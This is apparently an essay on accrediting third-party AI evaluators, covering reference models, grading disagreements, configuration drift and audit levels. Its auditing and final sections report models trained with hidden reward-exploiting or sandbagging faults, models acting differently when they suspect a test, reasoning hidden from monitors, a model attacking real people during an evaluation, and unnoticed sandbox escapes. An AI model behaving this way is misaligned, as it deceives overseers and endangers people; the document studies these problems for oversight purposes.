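Calibration laboratories have a commercial reason not to inflate their uncertainty, since their customers want precise measurements. A developer that pays for an evaluation may not mind a vague result, and may even prefer one if its model is close to a regulatory threshold. A scheme for AI evaluators would therefore need to cap the uncertainty they can claim. With a cap of 8 points, this evaluator could not have passed. The uncertainty of the reference value needs a limit too. If CAISI's own uncertainty had been 10 points, the evaluator would have passed with its original claim of 7.

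Even a competent evaluator that states its uncertainty honestly will fail about one comparison in 20 by chance. In tests with many measurement points, typically ten or more, Guerrieri and colleagues allow for this by letting a laboratory have some scores outside the limits. An AI proficiency test could similarly include a dozen separate sets of tasks.

The formula also treats a result ten points above the reference value the same as one ten points below it. This makes sense for physical weights, but an AI evaluator can get a higher score by drawing out abilities that CAISI missed. If an evaluator reported 72%, the organiser would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the model had cheated, the grading was too generous or the reference value was too low.

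Under NVLAP, if a laboratory claims an uncertainty close to that of a national institute, experts from such an institute assess it and review its calculations. The laboratory must also take part in comparisons about as rigorous as those between national institutes. The best AI evaluators might need similar checks.

### A reference model

An open-weight model is the obvious item to circulate. Every evaluator can download the same files, which do not wear out, and all of them can run the test at the same time.

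However, identical files can behave differently in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which UK AISI (2026) describes as the network's first guidance on best practice, warns outside evaluators that companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. One company might limit how much text the model can take in, and another might store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. An evaluator that runs the model itself might format conversations incorrectly. Faults like these are hard to spot in an average score.

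An organiser would therefore have to specify the exact model files, the numerical precision, the software that runs the model and the conversation format. It could instead run the model on a server and give every evaluator access. This would test only the evaluators' harnesses and would be closer to their usual work on commercial models, which the developer normally runs. Sending out the files would also test whether an evaluator can set up a model correctly.

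The network advises evaluators to compare their early results with published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a faulty setup, but published scores are unsuitable for a proficiency test because evaluators could tune their setups to match them. For example, CAISI has published a score of 39.3% for GLM-5.2 on its hacking challenges, so an evaluator could keep adjusting its harness until it got about 39%. The organiser would need to use tasks with no published score for the reference model and withhold the reference value until every evaluator had reported.

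### When government institutes tested the same model

The closest precedent is a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The results are in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since been renamed.

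| Institute | GSM8K: school mathematics problems (% correct) | SQuAD2.0: reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave.

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first result was 6.5 points lower. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the institutes traced the differences to their limits on the length of the model's output and to the software that extracted its final answer. Singapore then corrected its result.

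The institutes did not calculate proficiency scores, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The ± figures match the usual formula for a standard error, so they have to be doubled. If the American result is the reference and Singapore's missing uncertainty is calculated with the same formula, Singapore's first mathematics result scores about −3, which is outside the limit of −1, and its corrected result scores about −0.1. A proficiency test would therefore have caught Singapore's problem. The British result is almost exactly at the limit.

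On the reading test, Singapore scores about −5 and the UK about −9, but neither made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test. The other two teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. To pass, the UK would have had to state an uncertainty of more than nine points instead of less than one. To compare evaluators on such a test, an organiser would have to prescribe the instructions or require evaluators to include the effect of their own choices in their stated uncertainty.

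### Disagreements about grading

Two later exercises showed that grading can cause even larger differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Many of the prompts asked for help with crimes or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the main tests. The participating institutes graded the answers in languages their staff knew and compared their grades with those of a language model acting as judge.

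The people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on at most 5% of the answers in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

The human grades were not a perfect reference either. Graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the right grade could depend on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada.

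The next exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders disagreed with one AI judge on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on 23–41%. In some cases, an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), in a follow-up joint evaluation of how agents leak data, note that such inconsistencies can come from different opinions about a task and its context.

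An organiser could test grading separately by giving every evaluator the same 200 transcripts to grade, instead of a model to run, and comparing their grades with those agreed by a panel of experts. This would be inexpensive because nobody would have to run a model. The results would also show whether two evaluators got different scores because they ran the model differently or because they graded its answers differently.

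### Which settings matter

In another part of the agent exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office studied how test settings affect hacking scores. They first ran two open models with the same settings, then each changed some settings and kept the rest fixed.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. On Cybench, the harder benchmark, one model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but doubling the budget barely improved its success rate. Repeating each task reduced uncertainty for about the first five attempts, then made little difference.

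This is more encouraging than the pilot, in which different instructions probably accounted for much of a nine-point gap. But the institutes tried only a few changes on two models. An organiser would need to run a similar study on each reference test to find out which settings to prescribe.

The US is not listed as a participant in either of the later exercises, although the agent exercise used an American implementation of Cybench. The US and UK have also tested models together, but there is little in their published results to show how closely they agree. In 2024 both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes first joint test results* (2024) quotes the institutes as saying they ran "separate but complementary tests". In 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published one combined set of results for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese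 model. If each institute ran some of the same tasks independently and published its own scores, their joint evaluations would also compare the two laboratories.

### Models with planted faults

Some evaluators look for hidden problems instead of measuring a score. An organiser can test them by training a model to have a particular fault and seeing whether they find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rates its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the fault was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

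In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention a similar trial by another group, in which auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. A pass should therefore count only for the kind of access the auditor had. An evaluator that found a fault using the training data has not shown that it could find it through a chat window, which may be all that a developer offers.

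Human teams can play each game only once because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues made repeated trials possible by building 56 models and an AI investigator. They chose 14 faults, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each fault into a model in four ways, which included training the model not to confess.

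The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After each investigation it listed ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool raised success to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text. Another tool altered the tested model's internal activity to make it more honest, but success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often claimed faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

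The collection is public, so it is better for practice than for an accreditation exam. An auditor who knew the list could name any ten of the 14 faults without testing the model and include the right one 71% of the time, a higher rate than the best tool achieves. An exam organiser would have to plant secret faults and allow fewer guesses. The exam should also include some models without a planted fault, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

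The exam would need many models too. If an auditor found the faults in seven out of ten models, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 35% to 93%. Human auditors might need weeks to investigate enough models for a useful result.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they added the faults through narrow extra training, which can leave clear traces inside a model. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The original model also had quirks, so an auditor might report a real problem that nobody had planted. The organiser would have to check such findings before marking them wrong.

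### Commutability

Medical laboratories have long known that a test item can behave differently from the samples they normally analyse. Blood products made for proficiency tests are often processed to preserve them, and the processing can affect some measuring methods more than others. Two laboratories might then disagree on the test item but agree on patient samples, or the reverse.

A reference material is commutable if it behaves like real samples when laboratories measure it by different methods. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that commutability applies to a particular pair of methods. The same material may be commutable for one pair but not for another.

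*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared five portable glucose meters with a laboratory analyser. The commercial control materials were not shown to be commutable on any of the meters. Whole-blood samples that the researchers prepared were commutable on three or four of them, depending on the glucose level.

To check commutability, researchers measure many real samples by both methods and see whether the reference material fits the same pattern. In *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, laboratories measured vitamin D in blood serum from 50 individual donors and in reference materials from NIST. In one analysis, the researchers plotted each laboratory's donor results against those from a reference method, fitted a line, and calculated the range around it in which 95% of new samples should fall. A reference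 material inside that range counts as commutable.

CAISI could do the same with AI models. The evaluators' harnesses would be the methods, new frontier models would be the patient samples, and the old open-weight model would be the reference material. Suppose an evaluator's harness and CAISI's give the same score on the reference model, but on 20 newer models the evaluator's scores average 12 points lower than CAISI's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference for another new model should then be between about −18 and −6. The reference model's difference of zero is well outside this range, so the evaluator could pass the proficiency test and still seriously underestimate new models.

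In the agent exercise, the institutes varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. At higher temperatures, one model solved significantly fewer hacking tasks, while the other did about as well as before. Two evaluators who used different temperatures could therefore agree about the second model but disagree about the first. Seah and colleagues suggest that the models responded differently because their other sampling settings differed.

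Planted faults have the same weakness. Most of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools helped the investigator with the models that were easiest to audit. With the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools made the investigator less successful than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than about two points. An auditor who did well on the easy models might therefore have learned methods that fail on the hard ones. Nobody knows which kind of model future frontier models will resemble, so an organiser should include several kinds.

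### Does passing on an old model prove competence on a new one?

Passing a proficiency test on an old model is better evidence of basic competence than of skill with a stronger model. Some problems have little to do with the model's capability. In the 2024 pilot, the mathematics scores differed because of output limits and the software that extracted the answers. An evaluator that makes such mistakes with an old model will probably make them with a new one, so failing the test is a serious warning.

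A pass is weaker evidence, because a stronger model can expose weaknesses in a harness that an older model does not. In the agent exercise, for example, evaluators with token budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million would have got nearly the same Cybench result for the model that kept running out of tokens. But in other hacking tests, which the network's guidance cites, UK AISI found that larger budgets raised success rates. If a new model could make good use of 5 million tokens, the evaluator with the smaller budget would underestimate it, and a check using the old model would not have revealed the problem.

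The old model may also be unable to do the tasks that matter most. In the hardest stage of ExploitBench, a model has to run code of its choice on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did it in about 20 on average. A good evaluator and a poor one would probably both report zero for Kimi K3, so their agreement would not show whether they could measure this ability in a stronger model. A test that is too easy, as GSM8K was for Llama, has the opposite problem, so a useful reference model should pass some of the tasks and fail others.

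One remedy is to replace the reference model often. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with an American model from six months earlier, so a recent open-weight model need not be far behind the frontier. Medical laboratories also have to replace reference materials when a batch runs out. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* calls commutability essential for such materials but says a full assessment is demanding. Similarly, CAISI would have to check each new reference model against current frontier models.

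To check whether agreement on the reference model carries over to new frontier models, CAISI and the accredited evaluators would have to run a few common tasks on the same version of a new model. The developer would have to cooperate, and each evaluator would have to pay for the extra runs, but a few comparisons a year might be enough.

An evaluator's scope of accreditation could name the most capable model on which its results had agreed with CAISI's, just as a calibration company's scope may cover only weights up to ten kilograms. If the evaluator tested a much stronger model, its report would have to warn readers that the result was outside its accreditation.

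## What happens when the model changes after the test?

A calibrated instrument can correctly measure something that changes. If a room warms by six degrees between morning and afternoon, a good thermometer gives a correct reading both times, but it would be a mistake to rely on the morning reading in the afternoon. Similarly, if an evaluator scores a model in March and the developer later updates it, the score is still correct for the March version but may no longer describe the model people are using.

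Reference weights change too, usually slowly and by accident, so laboratories recalibrate them. But developers change their models often and on purpose.

### What makes it the same model?

A developer can change the system around a model without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift" and warns that it can make an audit misleading. Before anyone applies a test result to a model in use, at least five things should match between the tested system and the one in use.

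| What should match | Example of a change | Who could make it without telling the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training, or storing the numbers less precisely to save memory | The developer or the company that hosts the model |
| System instructions | A new paragraph about which requests to refuse | The developer, or a business that builds a product on the model |
| Safeguards | A filter that lets through more requests | The developer or the host |
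| Tools | Access to a web browser | The developer or a customer |
| Computing budget per task | Less time to reason before answering | The developer, the host or a customer |

Brundage and colleagues also list the model's memory, the sources it searches, and the routing rules that decide which of several models answers a request. A company could change the routing for some users, or at certain times of day, so two customers of the same product might be using different models.

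An evaluator can easily identify downloaded weights by publishing their SHA-256 fingerprint, which anyone with the same files can reproduce. The fingerprint does not cover the other four rows of the table. With a hosted model, an outside evaluator usually sees only its name and answers.

### How far do scores move?

Hosted models sometimes change without notice. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some companies let customers see these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach hosted models, at ten providers. It requested a single token from each endpoint every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities. It found 37 changes, so the detected changes affected at most about a fifth of the endpoints.

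In 34 of the 37 cases, the endpoint served an open-weight model, which customers might expect to be stable because its files are public. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly.

The study does not show how far any test score moved. New software that does the same arithmetic faster can shift the probabilities slightly without making a model noticeably better or worse at hacking.

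*The Moving Target* (2026) measured scores directly, but for announced releases. It tested successive versions of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 200 items, drawn from modified versions of trustworthiness benchmarks. From one release to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 6.4 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the analysis. That is several times the movement the researchers would expect by chance, though they present the comparison as descriptive, not as a formal significance test. If scores for a dangerous ability move by a similar average amount, a regulator with a threshold of 50% could not safely apply one release's score of 44% to the next release. The study did not cover larger models or commercial hosted ones.

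*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a larger, well-known change from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June under the same model name. The later version had started to put extra formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly. The fall was real for a customer whose software ran the code automatically, but it did not mean that GPT-4 had become that much worse at programming. An evaluator who finds a sudden change in a score should read the transcripts before deciding what the change means.

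The evidence on the other parts of the table is thinner and mixed. Leaving out one prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, but different instructions had no significant effect on the hacking agents, and larger computing budgets helped only in some tests. None of these comparisons measured how a weaker filter affects a safeguard score, which may matter most to a regulator. A surveyor can correct a steel tape for temperature with a known formula, but an evaluator has no such formula for a new system instruction and has to rerun the test.

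### Releases and review cycles

On 18 November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The table shows how many models a developer would release at that pace during various reviews.

| Review | Time | Releases at Google's pace |
|---|---|---|
| A short outside audit | 3 weeks | 2 |
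| Longest gap between assessment reports in one proposed US law | 6 months | 15 |
| Government review of the second Go cryptographic module | Just under 7 months | 17 |
| Annual audit of a developer's safety practices | 1 year | 30 |
| Gap between NVLAP's regular visits to a laboratory | 2 years | 59 |

Seven weeks is a short period, and the pace may not last. Some releases will also be smaller or cheaper versions of other models and may not need a full evaluation. Even so, a certificate that took seven months would usually arrive too late.

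NVLAP assessors examine the laboratory, not the models it tests, so the two-year gap between their visits is less worrying than it might seem. A laboratory's record-keeping and training do not become outdated when Google releases a model, though its test methods might. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. An accreditation body might have to review an AI evaluator's methods several times a year but visit its offices much less often.

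### Version labels and expiry dates

The easiest remedy is to attach every result to one version. *The Moving Target* recommends recording the exact version and the test date, and testing again after each materially new release instead of reusing the old score. A label for a frontier model should also give the settings in the first table. Labeling takes little effort and prevents accidental confusion between versions, but it provides no information about the next version. Customers of a hosted model also have to rely on the company's word that the label still applies.

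An expiry date limits how long people can rely on an old result. NIST's gas programme sets shorter certification periods for gases that react easily, and an AI scheme could likewise set shorter periods for systems that change often. If changes come at random, the chance that a system has changed by the time its certificate expires is

1 − e<sup>−t/m</sup>

where t is the length of the certificate and m is the average time between changes. Suppose a developer makes a relevant change every two months on average. A six-month certificate would be out of date by its last day 95% of the time, a one-month certificate 39% of the time, and a one-week certificate 11% of the time. Even a very short certificate would not protect customers from a change made the day after the test.

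Frequent renewal is affordable for automated tests such as CAISI's hacking challenges, which would cost at most about $2,000 to run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Expert work is much more expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even their most limited kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so monthly renewal would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. A certificate could therefore have two expiry dates, an earlier one for the automated scores and a later one for the experts' findings.

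### Which changes should trigger a new test?

A certificate could instead lapse when the model changes, if someone defines what counts as a change. Cryptographic modules have detailed rules for this. For AI, a useful example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The bill, H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised bill, which may define a change differently.

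The July bill defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. By the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it would have to publish a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments.

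The definition is circular. A developer would use it to find out whether a change calls for a new risk assessment, but a change meets the definition only if it makes one necessary. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations, which the Commerce Department would have to issue within 180 days. Each large developer would also explain in its safety framework how it decides. Three updates show what the regulations would need to settle.

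**New weights.** Suppose a developer trains a model for another month and then offers it under the old name. If the result counts as a "new" model, the developer has to publish a report anyway. If not, the definition fits poorly, because extra training changes the model, not its deployment. The drafters probably meant to cover training, since another definition in the bill mentions fine-tuning "or other substantial modification", and emergency orders against a model would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. The regulations could remove the doubt by counting any change to the weights and using a quick test to decide whether it is significant.

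**A new tool.** If the developer lets the model run programs on a user's computer, the definition fits well, because this is clearly a new feature and it could help the model carry out a cyberattack. A calculator is also a new feature, but it would hardly require an assessment of catastrophic risk. The case is harder when a customer connects a powerful tool to the model, because the developer has not changed anything.

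Suppose the developer adjusts a filter so that it blocks fewer questions about dangerous viruses. None of the bill's examples involves weakening a protection, but a large enough adjustment would be a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. The developer would be the first to judge the change, and it has a commercial reason to call it minor, since a looser filter wrongly blocks fewer customers. Another rule might apply if the change significantly altered the developer's safety framework. The developer would then have to publish a justification, but could do so up to 30 days after the change.

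Small changes can also add up. Suppose the regulations require a full evaluation whenever a model's score on a quick test differs by at least five points from the previous version's score. A developer could make five updates that each raised the model's hacking score by three points, for a total of 15, and never trigger an evaluation. If the rule compared each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, the second update would trigger one.

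Two provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives bill do not depend on the developer's judgement. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, and an IVO would have seven days to submit a new report after determining that a change to the model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Neither provision would reveal a change that the developer failed to report, so both are useful only if someone outside the company learns about the change.

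### Short tests during deployment

Outsiders can detect some unreported changes by regularly sending a hosted model the same prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method called B3IT, which needs only the model's answers, not their probabilities. It first looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely. On these prompts, even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter how often each answer appears.

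Suppose a model answers a border input with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time. After an update it answers "red" 80% of the time. If the evaluator asks 50 times before the update and 50 times after, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 50 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points

The shift of 30 points is more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The check is cheap because the answers can be a single token long. In the researchers' tests, B3IT cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers. They also found border inputs easily on most of the commercial models they tried.

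The alarm shows only that the answers have changed. The cause might be a dangerous new ability or a harmless software update. The check could also miss a new tool or a looser filter if it does not change the answers to the chosen prompts.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no signal works across all updates for predicting which answers have become worse. One candidate was the shift in the probability a model gives to an answer. On a set of programming problems, this identified the worsened answers fairly well after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but it was not clearly better than chance after the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

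An evaluator could instead repeat part of the original test, but a short test misses moderate changes. Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks, and a quarter of the variance comes from its inconsistency between attempts. If the evaluator repeats 50 tasks once each, the standard error of the change in score is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 2 accounts for variation in both the old score and the new one. A change of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance, so this check would miss the average change between releases in *The Moving Target*. With 200 tasks, the evaluator could detect changes of about 5 points, but the repeat test would no longer be short.

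A sensible routine would combine the methods. An automated check could run every hour, an alarm could prompt a test with a few hundred tasks, and a large change in the test score could lead to a new evaluation. The hourly check would cost little. The main expense would be responding to false alarms, whose number would depend on how often the provider made harmless changes.

### Continuous audit and the four assurance levels

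Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

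They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can establish about changes | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Very little after the test | Practices that differ from the company's documents; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
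| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Whether the model in use is the one examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most material changes, through continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Changes that the company tries to hide | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

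At AAL-1, the auditor tests several versions of one system from outside, can turn some filters on and off, and sees a little internal information. The auditor largely accepts what the company says. After three weeks of testing, the auditor would typically conclude that there was no evidence the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

AAL-2 adds internal records, interviews with staff in several departments, and the right to remove every safeguard. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described, and compares statistical signatures of the tested model and the model in use. This comparison could work much like the checks on border inputs.

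An AAL-3 auditor can examine any model, system or decision. The company also has to account for its computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap in the records. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and test the hardware for tampering. Countries might need this level to verify an agreement with each other about AI, the paper suggests.

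In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-2 possible by the middle of the year with some investment. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

Continuous audit could be cheaper than repeated audits for a developer that releases models quickly. At 30 releases a year, a separate AAL-1 audit of each would cost $9 million to $18 million, compared with several million for a year of AAL-3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. The shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko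 that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so they will soon have to make some of these choices. The control standards are due in January, so the companies may sign contracts before they know what the standards require. The contracts could still specify which changes the companies must report to the auditors and how soon.

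### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model for its own research before releasing it, or may never release it. Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product. Outside researchers cannot send prompts to an internal model. An AAL-1 audit of the public product would reveal little about the internal model, and putting an expiry date on the public model's certificate would not solve this problem.

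The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification also leaves a gap. The July bill defines it as a change in how a developer deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. Read literally, this excludes any change to a model that never leaves the company. Other parts of the bill do cover internal models. The IVO would have to assess the risks of internal use, and large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of those risks every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule.

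The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which a company could replace its internal model several times.

For internal models, something other than a release would have to trigger a new test. The trigger could be a developer giving a new version permission to run experiments or edit the company's code. Only someone with access to the company's records would know when that had happened, so this trigger would probably require an audit at AAL-2 or above.

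## What happens when models recognise, learn or outgrow the test?

An AI model may respond to the test itself, whereas a weight presses on a balance in the same way whether or not a technician is reading the dial. The model may detect signs of a test, it may have seen the questions in training, or it may have become too capable for the tasks to measure. Any of these can distort a score even if the evaluator tests the right version of the model with the right settings.

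### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

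A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audit. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

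In the essay, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without those two facts, nobody can correct the audit's results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

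Evaluators who count how often a model writes that it suspects a test will probably miss some of its suspicions. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much without writing could presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it.

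### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

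The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls it very tentative. But a second observation supports the same conclusion. On a wider set of tasks with deliberate temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose flaws were accidental, and peralice came to think that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. A laboratory that tested only with deliberate temptations would have reported a large improvement in honesty.

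A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, so evaluators cannot assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the same situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

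Even a rate that seems unrelated to test awareness may depend on it. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If it refused partly because it suspected a test, it might refuse less often outside tests, and its overall rate of unnoticed escape could be anywhere from 16% to 45%.

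Capability tests are less exposed to this problem. A model cannot break into a practice computer just because it has recognised the exercise. It could underperform on purpose, so if the grading is sound, awareness can make a capability score too low but not too high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, though it lists the possibility that they do as another limitation.

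### Why laboratories would agree on the wrong answer

If suspicion changes a model's behaviour in every laboratory, comparing laboratories will not reveal the change. Suppose T is the rate at which a model cheats in ordinary use, b is the shift caused by suspicion, and each laboratory adds a small error e of its own. An outside evaluator's result x and the government's reference value X are then

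x = T + b + e<sub>lab</sub>

X = T + b + e<sub>ref</sub>

A proficiency test measures the difference between a laboratory's result and the reference value, x − X. This equals e<sub>lab</sub> − e<sub>ref</sub>, because the shift b is in both values and cancels out. If the model cheats on 30% of real tasks but only 10% of tasks that look like tests, four careful laboratories might report 9%, 10%, 10% and 11%. Averaging a hundred such results would still give about 10%.

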